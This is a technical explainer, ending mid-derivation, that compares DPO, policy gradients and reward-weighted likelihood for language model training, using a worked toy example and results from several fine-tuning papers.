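# How contrastive preference losses relate to policy gradients and reward-weighted likelihood in language model training

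## The three kinds of update and what it means for two of them to be equivalent

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it produces an output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then train it to answer questions and solve problems in a second phase called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers; preference fine-tuning, which uses human judgments of which answer is better; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

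Most training on judged outputs uses one of three kinds of parameter update. A contrastive preference loss takes two outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred, and falls as the log-probability of the preferred output rises relative to that of the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known example. A policy gradient method samples outputs from the model itself, scores them, and changes the parameters to raise the average score. Reward-weighted likelihood trains the model to imitate given outputs, as supervised fine-tuning does, but gives each one a non-negative weight that grows with its score.

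Researchers regularly prove that two of these methods are equivalent, or that one is a special case of another. The proofs are usually correct, but "equivalent" can mean several different things, and two losses with the same solution can still push a model in different directions at every training step.

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to output y after prompt x. The reward r(x,y) is the score of that output. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, and the log-ratio log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) measures how much an output's log-probability has changed since then. The prompt is fixed from here on, so the notation omits x, and E_μ[…] means the average over outputs y drawn from a distribution μ.

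The usual distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = E_p[ log p(y) − log q(y) ]

KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over the policy's outputs, so it grows large when the policy gives high probability to outputs that the reference model almost never produces. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's outputs, so it grows large when the policy almost never produces outputs that the reference model does. The direction also determines what data a developer needs. Lowering KL(p‖π) for a fixed target p is ordinary maximum likelihood on samples from p, while lowering KL(π‖p) requires samples from the policy.

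### A weight, a source and a gradient

All three recipes fit one formula:

update = E_D[ w(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The gradient ∇log π(y) points in the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The outputs y come from D. The weight w(y) scales the gradient for each output, and a negative weight reverses it to lower that output's log-probability.

| Recipe | Source D | Weight w(y) |
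|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference loss | Judged pairs, usually from a fixed dataset | Positive on the preferred output, equal and negative on the dispreferred one; the size depends on the current policy |
| Policy gradient | The current policy | Reward minus a baseline; either sign |
| Reward-weighted likelihood | A fixed dataset or an earlier policy | Non-negative, larger for higher reward |

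*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several policy-gradient methods in this form, and calls the weight on each token's gradient the "gradient coefficient". In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct sampled outputs, it is 1 for every token in a correct output and 0 for every token in a wrong one.

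The paper also compares two versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that use the same weight but different sources. One sampled outputs from the initial model, the other from the current policy. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, the two versions performed about equally early in training, and the second did clearly better later. This fits the formula, because the two sources start as nearly the same distribution and diverge as the policy changes. The model is small by current standards, so the size of the gap means little now.

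The weight in a policy gradient is usually called the "advantage". Classically, the advantage is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions available in that state. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list more than two dozen weight functions for language model training and observe that few of them match that definition, so they prefer the neutral term "policy weights". Below, "advantage" means the reward minus the baseline.

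### One prompt, three outputs, two parameters

A very small model is enough to watch these updates agree and disagree. Take one prompt with three possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Reward | Features φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | (0, 2) |

The model has two parameters, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), which both start at zero. It adds θ·φ to each output's starting log-probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The features stand in for a neural network's shared weights. A and B both respond to θ₁, and A and C both respond to θ₂, so no output can change on its own.

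For a model of this form, ∇log π(y) equals the features of y minus the average features under the policy. The average at the start is 0.2·(1,1) + 0.1·(1,0) + 0.7·(0,2) = (0.3, 1.6). So:

- ∇log π(A) = (0.7, −0.6)
- ∇log π(B) = (0.7, −1.6)
- ∇log π(C) = (−0.3, 0.4)

Suppose a developer trains on A alone, by plain likelihood. Per unit of step size, a small step along (0.7, −0.6) raises log π(A) by 0.85 and log π(B) by 1.45, even though B never appeared in the data, and lowers log π(C) by 0.45. Contrasting A against B instead gives an update along (0, 1). A small step in that direction lowers log π(A), an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

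The example also shows that the common formula can describe the same update with different sources and weights. Training on A alone has source "always A" and weight 1. The policy produces A with probability 0.2, so on-policy sampling gives the same average update with a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 on A and 0 on B and C. *InfoSFT* (2026) interprets supervised fine-tuning this way, as a policy gradient with an implied reward of 1/π(y) on the given answer and 0 on all others, so unlikely answers carry the largest rewards. Subtracting 1 from all three weights gives 4, −1 and −1 but leaves the average at (0.7, −0.6), so a pure imitation update can also be written with negative weights on B and C.

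*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) proves the token-level version of this identity and correctly concludes that signed weights alone do not distinguish one method from another. It also cautions that the earlier tokens in a real demonstration still come from whoever wrote it, and rewriting the formula does not make them the model's own. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives a single estimator that covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its starting objective is the sum of expected success and closeness to demonstrations, so its gradient is also a sum. This is a good argument that the two methods can share a loss, but it gives no reason to think that either one alone would lead to the same policy.

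### The policy gradient and its baseline

The expected reward is Σ_y π(y) r(y), and only π(y) depends on the parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇E_π[r] = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y) = E_π[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is the policy gradient, which the REINFORCE algorithm estimates from samples. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies REINFORCE to language models and treats the entire output as a single action, because the reward arrives only when the output is complete.

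A baseline b is a number subtracted from the reward. It leaves the average update alone because probabilities sum to one:

E_π[ b ∇log π(y) ] = b Σ_y ∇π(y) = b ∇(1) = 0

In the example, the policy gradient at the start is 0.2·(0.7, −0.6) = (0.14, −0.12) for every choice of b, but b changes how noisy an estimate of it is. If the developer estimates the gradient from a single sampled output, the total variance of the estimate is 0.136 with b = 0, 0.094 with b = 0.2 (the average reward), and 0.446 with b = 1. The average reward is the common choice but not quite the best constant. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) gives the formula for the best constant, which weights each reward by the squared size of its gradient. Here the best constant is 0.26, which gives a variance of 0.092.

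This argument requires the outputs to come from the policy itself. If they come from some other distribution μ, such as a stored dataset or an older copy of the model, the argument fails at the first step. *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) points out that E_μ[∇log π(y)] is in general not zero. It is the likelihood gradient for imitating μ. Subtracting a baseline b from off-policy rewards therefore subtracts b times an imitation update, so the choice of b affects how strongly the policy is pulled towards the data or pushed away from it.

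Let the three outputs in the example come from a dataset that contains each of them equally often:

| Baseline b | On-policy update | Off-policy update | Change in log π(A) per unit step, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.14, −0.12) | (0.23, −0.20) | +0.28 |
| 0.2 | (0.14, −0.12) | (0.16, −0.08) | +0.16 |
| 1/3 (average reward in the data) | (0.14, −0.12) | (0.11, 0) | +0.08 |
| 1 | (0.14, −0.12) | (−0.13, 0.40) | −0.33 |

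With b = 1, the only correct output, A, loses probability. The update doesn't act on A directly, but it lowers the probabilities of B and C, and A's probability falls too because the outputs share parameters.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such training ends up when every output has its own parameter. On-policy, the stable points are the reward-maximising policies whatever the baseline. Off-policy, the baseline changes the final policy. If the baseline is below the average reward of the data, the final policy does at least as well as the distribution that produced the data. Once the baseline reaches that average, the set of outputs with non-zero probability shrinks abruptly, typically to a single output. With off-policy data and rewards of 0 and 1, raising the baseline from 0 to 1 moves training from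 supervised learning on the good outputs to learning only from the bad ones.

The standard fix is importance sampling, which multiplies each weight by π(y)/μ(y). This restores (0.14, −0.12) exactly, for any b. It is rarely practical for whole outputs, because the ratio is a product over tokens and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. It also requires μ(y), which is unknown when people wrote the outputs.

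### The regularised optimum

Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on A. Developers usually want to keep the policy near the reference model, partly because a learned reward is accurate only on outputs of the kind it was fitted to. They maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β > 0 sets the price of moving away. The policy gradient for J has the familiar form, with the regularised return r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward. The best policy has a closed form, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built the DPO loss:

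π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The proof is short. Solve the formula for r(y), substitute the result into J, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero at π* and negative everywhere else, so π* is the unique maximum. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z by a factor that cancels, so only differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt matter.

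For β = 0.5 in the example, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for A and 1 for B and C. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1.478, 0.1 and 0.7, which sum to Z = 2.278, so π* ≈ (0.65, 0.04, 0.31). The parameters θ = (4, 2) give exactly this policy because θ·φ is 6 for A and 4 for B and C, a difference of 1/β = 2. The two KL divergences between this policy and the reference model are KL(π*‖π_ref) ≈ 0.47 and KL(π_ref‖π*) ≈ 0.42.

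At π* the regularised return is the same for every output. A has a reward of 1, and its higher log-ratio subtracts 0.59; B and C have a reward of 0, and their lower log-ratios add 0.41, so all three returns are 0.41. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use this fact to explain why some off-policy methods work without importance weights. If the baseline is the average regularised return in the data, every advantage is zero at π*, so the update is zero whichever distribution supplied the outputs.

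Cao and colleagues call an update consistent if it vanishes at the optimal policy and unbiased if it equals the true policy gradient everywhere. The second-to-last row of the baseline table shows a consistent update at the start of training, where all log-ratios are zero. This update is (0.11, 0), while the true gradient is (0.14, −0.12). They also prove a converse for the broad class of updates they study, which is that a consistent update must, at the optimum, either include importance weights for the whole output or combine KL regularisation with exactly this value of the baseline. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times a supervised gradient towards the data, so the choice of baseline can hide a likelihood term.

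### Four claims under one name

The weakest useful sense of equivalence is that two losses have the same optimum. This can hold even for methods that look unrelated. By the formula for J, a policy gradient on J lowers KL(π‖π*). Reward-weighted likelihood, with outputs sampled from π_ref and weighted by exp(r/β)/Z, lowers KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are zero only at π*, so π* is the optimum of both losses.

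The claim holds only if the model can represent π*. If we freeze θ₂ at zero in the example, A is always twice as likely as B. The policy gradient then settles on a policy that gives A a probability of about 0.41, and the weighted likelihood on one that gives it 0.46. Real networks are far more flexible than one parameter, but they use the same weights for many prompts, and a finite dataset covers only some of the outputs. A proof of a shared optimum is therefore best read as describing an ideal case.

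A different claim is that two losses make the same update at one particular policy, perhaps up to a positive factor that the learning rate can absorb. That policy is often the reference model, where every log-ratio is zero and many formulas simplify. In the example, the policy gradient on J starts at (0.14, −0.12) and the weighted-likelihood gradient starts at (0.39, −0.34), which points in the same direction and is 2.8 times as long. After one step to θ = (0.7, −0.6), the policy is about (0.35, 0.32, 0.33). The policy gradient there is (−0.06, 0.30) and the weighted-likelihood gradient is (0.03, 0.25), so the first lowers θ₁ while the second raises it. The two methods have the same initial direction and the same optimum, but they follow different paths to it.

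Two methods are equivalent in the strong sense if they give the same update at every policy. They are then the same method, provided that they also share their data, starting point and step sizes. For example, Cao and colleagues show that the off-policy update with the average-return baseline is, up to the factor 2β, gradient descent on the variance of the regularised return over the data. This holds because the parameters enter that return only through −β log π(y), so differentiating a squared deviation from the mean produces the deviation times ∇log π(y). Even this kind of equivalence is between average updates, and two estimators with the same mean can differ in noise, as the on-policy baselines did.

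Finally, two methods may agree only on how they rank outputs. That ranking can be by log-ratio or by probability, and the two can differ. At π*, outputs B and C have equal rewards and equal log-ratios, but C is seven times as probable as B because the reference model already favoured it, so only the ranking by log-ratio matches the order of the rewards. The ranking also determines little else about the policy. If A's reward rises from 1 to 3 while β stays at 0.5, the order of the three rewards doesn't change, but the optimal probability of A goes from 0.65 to 0.99.

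## Reward-weighted likelihood, from expectation maximisation to reweighted fine-tuning

Dayan and Hinton described the idea of reward-weighted likelihood in 1997, and Peters and Schaal applied it to robot control in 2007 under the name reward-weighted regression. The idea is to treat reinforcement learning as an estimation problem with missing data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace the current methods for language models back to both papers.

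### Success as an observed event

Suppose every output either succeeds or fails, and output y succeeds with probability r(y). The policy's overall chance of success is its expected reward:

V(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) = E_π[r(y)]

Suppose we observe that the policy succeeded but not which output it produced. The policy that makes this observation most probable maximises log V(π), and therefore also maximises expected reward. The output is the missing data. Expectation maximisation (EM), the standard algorithm for maximum likelihood with missing data, alternates between two steps.

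The expectation step works out which output was probably responsible. If the current policy π_old succeeded, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it had produced y:

q(y) = π_old(y) r(y) / V(π_old)

The maximisation step then fits a new policy to q by maximum likelihood. It maximises

Σ_y q(y) log π(y) = E_π_old[ r(y) log π(y) ] / V(π_old)

So the developer samples outputs from the old policy, multiplies each log-probability by its reward, and trains as usual. The rewards can be any non-negative numbers, not just probabilities, because their scale cancels in q.

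A complete round never lowers the expected reward. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log V(π) ≥ Σ_y q(y) log( π(y) r(y) / q(y) )

The two sides are equal at π = π_old, so a new policy that raises the right-hand side raises log V by at least as much.

When the maximisation step begins, the policy is still π_old, so the gradient of E_π_old[r(y) log π(y)] equals the policy gradient. In the three-output example this is (0.14, −0.12). The two methods differ after the first gradient update, because the policy gradient method draws new samples from the updated policy while the maximisation step keeps fitting samples from π_old.

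The difference between the two methods is easy to see if we add a constant to the reward, so that A earns 2 and B and C earn 1. The first update is still (0.14, −0.12) for both methods, because a constant doesn't change the average update on-policy. After a step to θ = (0.7, −0.6), the policy gradient is (0.12, −0.01), but the reward-weighted update on the original samples is (−0.30, 0.58), which pushes both parameters back towards their starting values.

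If the developer trains to convergence on the original samples, and the model can represent any distribution, the fitted policy is q itself:

| Constant added to every reward | Weights on A, B, C | Fitted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | (0.33, 0.08, 0.58) |
| 10 | 11, 10, 10 | (0.22, 0.10, 0.69) |

The policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on A in all three rows. In general, one full round raises the expected reward by Var(r)/(E[r] + c), where c is the constant and the variance and mean are those of the original reward under π_old, so a large constant means the round barely changes the model.

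For a reward of 0 or 1, adding a constant c to the reward has the same effect as a KL penalty. With c = 1, A's weight is twice that of B and C. The exponential weight exp(r/β) gives the same ratio when β = 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44, so (0.33, 0.08, 0.58) is the regularised optimum π* for that β, although the loss contains no penalty. Adding a constant doesn't change the ratios between exponential weights, because it multiplies all of them by the same factor. Rescaling the reward does change them, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, whereas the ratios between linear weights stay the same.

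Drawing fresh outputs from the updated policy after every round also removes most of the problem, because the weights compound. With c = 1, the probability of A reaches 0.50 after two rounds and 0.89 after five, and exceeds 0.99 after ten. The constant then affects only how fast the probability rises, whereas on a fixed dataset it determines the final value.

### Sampling around a known answer

EM needs outputs that already earn some reward, and a randomly initialised model produces almost none. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, avoided this problem by sampling near the ground-truth answer instead of from the model. Their tasks were speech recognition and translation, where a wrong output can be nearly right, but ordinary maximum likelihood treats every output other than the given answer y* as equally wrong.

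Their method, RAML, draws training outputs from

q(y|y*) = exp(r(y, y*)/τ) / Z

where r measures similarity to y*, Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and the temperature τ sets how far the samples spread. In the experiments, r was the negative edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sentence into the other. To draw a sample, the program first picks a distance, taking into account how many sentences lie at that distance, and then picks a sentence there. The model then trains on the sample by plain likelihood. At τ = 0 the sample is always y*, and the method reduces to ordinary supervised learning.

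RAML minimises KL(q‖π), whereas reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across outputs, minimises KL(π‖q) for the same q. Norouzi and colleagues point out that the two losses have the same optimum, but that only RAML can train without sampling from the model.

An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model, so the RAML target does not depend on the starting policy. If A is the ground-truth answer in the example and τ = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.79 for A and about 0.11 each for B and C. In the regularised optimum with β = 0.5, which was (0.65, 0.04, 0.31), C is still much more likely than B because the starting policy favoured it.

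RAML beat maximum likelihood on both tasks. The best results came from distributions so broad that the model rarely saw the original sentence during training. The models were recurrent networks from 2016, trained from scratch, so the scores matter less today than the method. RAML depends on a similarity measure that reflects output quality, and edit distance often doesn't, because changing a single digit can make a mathematical solution wrong.

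Later methods mostly keep the given answer and change how strongly the model imitates it. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) classifies these methods by the target distribution they imply for each token. It points out that reweighting the loss on one observed token does not specify how to distribute the remaining probability among other tokens, which RAML does specify.

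### Filtered data and the lower bound

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is reward-weighted likelihood with weights of 0 and 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) are two well-known methods of this type. Each round trains the model towards the sampling policy conditioned on success.

Qin and Springenberg show that this kind of supervised fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Their proof starts by rewriting the expected reward as an average over outputs from the reference model:

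V(π) = E_π_ref[ (π(y)/π_ref(y)) r(y) ]

For any positive x, x ≥ 1 + log x. With x = π(y)/π_ref(y) and non-negative rewards, this gives

V(π) ≥ E_π_ref[ r(y) log π(y) ] + E_π_ref[ r(y) (1 − log π_ref(y)) ]

The second term doesn't depend on π. If r is 0 or 1, the first is the log-likelihood of the successful outputs, times the reference model's success rate. The two sides are equal at π = π_ref, and the gap grows as the policy moves away from π_ref. In the example, the bound is 0.2·(1 + log(π(A)/0.2)). It equals the expected reward of 0.2 at the start, but when π(A) reaches 1, the bound is 0.52 and the expected reward is 1.

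The constant doesn't affect training, but it changes what the result means. Qin and Springenberg leave it out of their inequality for filtered data, which makes the inequality trivial, because the log-probability of a text is never positive and so the right-hand side can't exceed zero. With the constant, the bound guarantees that a policy that fits the filtered data better than the reference model does also has a higher expected reward. It doesn't guarantee that the policy with the best fit has the highest possible reward.

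Their toy problem shows the difference. A player chooses between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always pays out. The reference policy picks each lever half the time. After filtering for successes, one third of the data are left pulls and two thirds are right pulls. Supervised training copies those proportions, which raises the average payout from 3/4 to 5/6, while always pulling right would earn 1. Fresh samples would help here too, since a second round of sampling and filtering would move the policy to one fifth left and four fifths right.

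Importance weights can improve the result without new samples. Qin and Springenberg introduce an auxiliary distribution q and apply the same inequality to π(y)/q(y), which gives the training objective

E_π_ref[ (q(y)/π_ref(y)) r(y) log π(y) ]

This method is importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, or iw-SFT. If q equals the current policy, the bound is exact at that policy, and its gradient is the policy gradient. The tightest version is therefore ordinary importance sampling, which has large variance on long outputs. To limit the variance, iw-SFT uses a slightly older copy of the policy for q and clips or smooths the ratios.

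In the lever problem, iw-SFT learns to pull right every time. The information that makes this possible comes from π_ref, although the iw-SFT paper describes it as recovered from the discarded failures. The right lever accounts for two thirds of the successes, but the reference policy chose it only half the time, so its success rate must be higher. This inference requires the correct reference probabilities.

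That was the situation in their language model experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces written by another model, whose probabilities they couldn't compute, so they used the starting model as the reference. The weights then measured how much more probable each trace had become since training began, which is not the quantity in the proof. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for standard fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it was 64.1% compared with 60.6%. The two methods scored almost the same on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test.

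Later comparisons were less favourable to iw-SFT. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and measured an average accuracy of 33.0% for iw-SFT and 33.4% for standard fine-tuning; on code, the averages were 25.7% and 26.4%. The medical run also took about 16 times as long with iw-SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similar training behaviour for iw-SFT but better final results for its own method, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Both comparisons come from papers proposing competing methods, but neither supports a general advantage for importance weights.

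### Weighting by the model's own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) needs neither a reward nor a reference model. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, blame the implied reward of 1/π(y) in supervised fine-tuning for unstable training and poor generalisation. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by the model's own probability:

loss = −Σ_t sg[π(y_t)] log π(y_t)

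Here π(y_t) is the probability of token t given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The operator sg holds the weight constant during differentiation. Since π∇log π = ∇π, the method raises the sum of the token probabilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raises the sum of their logarithms.

If an entire output counts as one token, DFT gives a policy gradient. Training on A in the example produces 0.2·(0.7, −0.6) = (0.14, −0.12), the same update as a reward of 1 for A and 0 for every other output. *InfoSFT* describes this as an effective reward of 1. The equality fails when each token is weighted separately, because DFT then maximises the sum of the token probabilities, while the probability of the output is their product.

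Wu and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Token weights raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 31.6%. Weights based on the probability of the whole answer left it at 15.8%, because those probabilities are so small that the loss almost vanishes. The version that matches the theory had almost no effect on accuracy, at least at that learning rate, so the success of token weights needs a different explanation.

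The gains were large. Standard fine-tuning of the same model on 100,000 worked solutions reached only 18.0%. In another experiment, the model generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, and the correct ones became the training data. Plain likelihood training on these answers reached 24.0% and DFT 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for the online policy-gradient method GRPO. These figures are averages over 16 answers sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unmodified. A model that only put more probability on its best answer would also score higher on this measure, so some of the gain may come from sharper sampling.

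Li, Qiu and colleagues (*Beyond Log Likelihood*, 2025) independently tested essentially the same loss and found a likely reason for its success. They compared losses of the form (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the observed token. As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −log p. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the observed token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) has size p^α(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.01, this is 0.99 under the usual loss and 0.0099 under DFT. For a token with probability 0.9, it is 0.10 and 0.09. DFT therefore trains on likely tokens at nearly the usual rate and almost ignores very unlikely ones.

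Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% on mathematics with the usual loss and 36.5% with the DFT-like loss. When Li and colleagues kept the usual loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, accuracy rose to 38.2%. This is strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from skipping improbable tokens, an explanation that doesn't require a policy-gradient argument.

Skipping such tokens helps only if the model already knows the subject. On medical reasoning, Li and colleagues found no clear difference between the two losses, and on puzzles made of text drawn with keyboard characters, which the model had hardly met before, the usual loss won. Before training, the models gave the observed tokens an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and 0.01 in the puzzles. The original authors had found a similar limit on factual questions. These are average scores in per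 cent:

| Experiment | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Wu and colleagues) | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Li and colleagues) | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Factual questions (Wu and colleagues) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 |
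| Code, LLaMA-2-7B (Zhu and colleagues) | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the same question with synthetic data of controlled difficulty. DFT did better than standard fine-tuning when the examples were too hard for the size of the dataset, but it had trouble fitting highly complex data. These results fit the same explanation, since ignoring improbable tokens prevents some overfitting but also some learning.

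### Where the changing weights lead

The weights in DFT depend on the model's token probabilities, which training in turn changes. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed this feedback in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* for a fixed prefix, assuming that training reaches the optimum for the current weights before updating them. The new probability of each next token v is then proportional to p_data(v)·π_old(v), where p_data is the token's frequency in the data and π_old is its probability under the model before the round. Over many rounds, all the probability moves to the most frequent token. For example, if the data continue a prefix with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, standard fine-tuning learns those proportions, but DFT, starting from equal probabilities, gives the more common word about 98% after ten rounds.

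This is the EM update again, with p_data(v) in place of the reward. Unregularised reward maximisation should produce this collapse, so the collapse confirms the link to reinforcement learning and also shows its drawback. In a real dataset, however, a long prefix usually occurs only once. Both losses then have the same target, the single observed token, and differ mainly in which tokens the model learns first. *PriFT* (2026) shows this on one training example, where DFT quickly pushed many of the initially likely tokens towards a probability of 1 and left many unlikely ones near 0.

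One remedy is to freeze the token weights. *PriFT* takes them from the initial model, which makes the target a fixed distribution proportional to p_data(v)·π_ref(v). Hu and colleagues also use the initial model, but show it the correct final answer before it scores each token of the solution. By Bayes' rule, this gives more weight to tokens that make the correct answer easier to predict. Hu and colleagues report higher accuracy than standard fine-tuning and earlier weighting methods in most of their mathematics and code tests.

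In anchored supervised fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues keep the changing weights of the DFT loss and add a penalty, λ·KL(π_ref‖π), computed over the next-token distributions along each training answer. They set λ = 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty is itself a likelihood loss, and it stops the policy from assigning very low probability to tokens that are plausible under the reference model. The opposite direction, KL(π‖π_ref), worked less well in their tests.

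The largest improvement was in medicine. With 10,000 examples, the anchored method reached 42.0%, compared with 33.4% for standard fine-tuning and 42.3% for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that took over 30 times as long. In mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage over DFT was small and uneven. The anchored method reached 28.8% against DFT's 27.8% with 10,000 examples, 27.2% against 27.7% with 30,000, and 30.5% against 26.0% with 100,000. Keeping the reference model loaded raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, but a version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41 gigabytes and reached 39.5% in medicine.

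The medical result is hard to explain. With 10,000 examples, DFT alone scored below the untrained model, and standard fine-tuning with a KL penalty scored 31.0%, yet combining DFT with the penalty gained more than ten points. The paper also reports two different averages for DFT, 29.2% and 26.0%, in what appears to be the same experiment.

The theoretical explanation for DFT is weaker than the measurements. Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than standard fine-tuning whenever the policy assigns different probabilities to the training answers, and they use final accuracy as a stand-in for the bound's tightness. But DFT scored worse than standard fine-tuning in medicine. By their measure its bound would be looser there, which contradicts the theorem, so accuracy evidently depends on more than the bound.

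The ordinary likelihood loss can also serve as the anchor, and it needs no reference model. On mathematics this worked with a small coefficient, but accuracy fell from 27.5% to 16.8% as the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 10. The lower score is close to that of standard fine-tuning, as expected when the likelihood term dominates.

### No negative weights

In all these methods, the lowest weight an output can receive is zero. The EM derivation requires this because q(y) is a probability, and a negative reward would make q(y) negative. Subtracting a baseline is harmless in an on-policy policy gradient, but it is not allowed here because it can make rewards negative.

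On average this makes no difference at the first step, but it wastes samples. In the example, 80% of the sampled outputs are failures, and they contribute nothing to the reward-weighted likelihood gradient. A policy gradient with a baseline of 0.2 does use them. A sampled C contributes −0.2·(−0.3, 0.4) = (0.06, −0.08), which lowers the probability of C directly. With reward-weighted likelihood, a bad output loses probability only when other outputs gain it, and it may even gain probability for a while, as B does when the model first trains on A.

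The restriction also makes training stable. The log-probability of an output can't rise above zero, so an objective that only raises log-probabilities is bounded above. A fixed negative weight removes that bound, because the log-probability of a bad output can fall without limit. Methods that extend the EM derivation to bad outputs, such as PMPO, therefore need another way to keep the policy from changing too much.

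## Direct preference optimisation and its link to regularised reward maximisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives one output in every pair a negative weight, which reward-weighted likelihood does not allow. Rafailov and colleagues arrived at it while simplifying the standard two-stage method of training on human preferences. The developer first fits a reward model, a network that scores outputs, to people's choices between pairs of outputs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise J, the predicted reward minus the KL penalty. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on the policy, which has the same optimum under certain assumptions.

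### From a reward to a log-ratio

To infer rewards from choices, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference in reward matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(y₁) / (exp r(y₁) + exp r(y₂)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at zero. In the three-output example, people choose A over B, or A over C, with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and they choose between B and C at random. For a pair with preferred output y_w and rejected output y_l, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), the negative log-probability of the person's choice.

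DPO starts from the regularised optimum, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term is β times the log-ratio. The second is hard to compute, because Z is a sum over every possible text. But Z is the same for all outputs to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards:

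r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β [ log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ]

Inserting this in the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice in terms of π* and π_ref alone. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and fit it by maximum likelihood. With m for the margin, the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is

m = log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

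loss = −log σ(βm)

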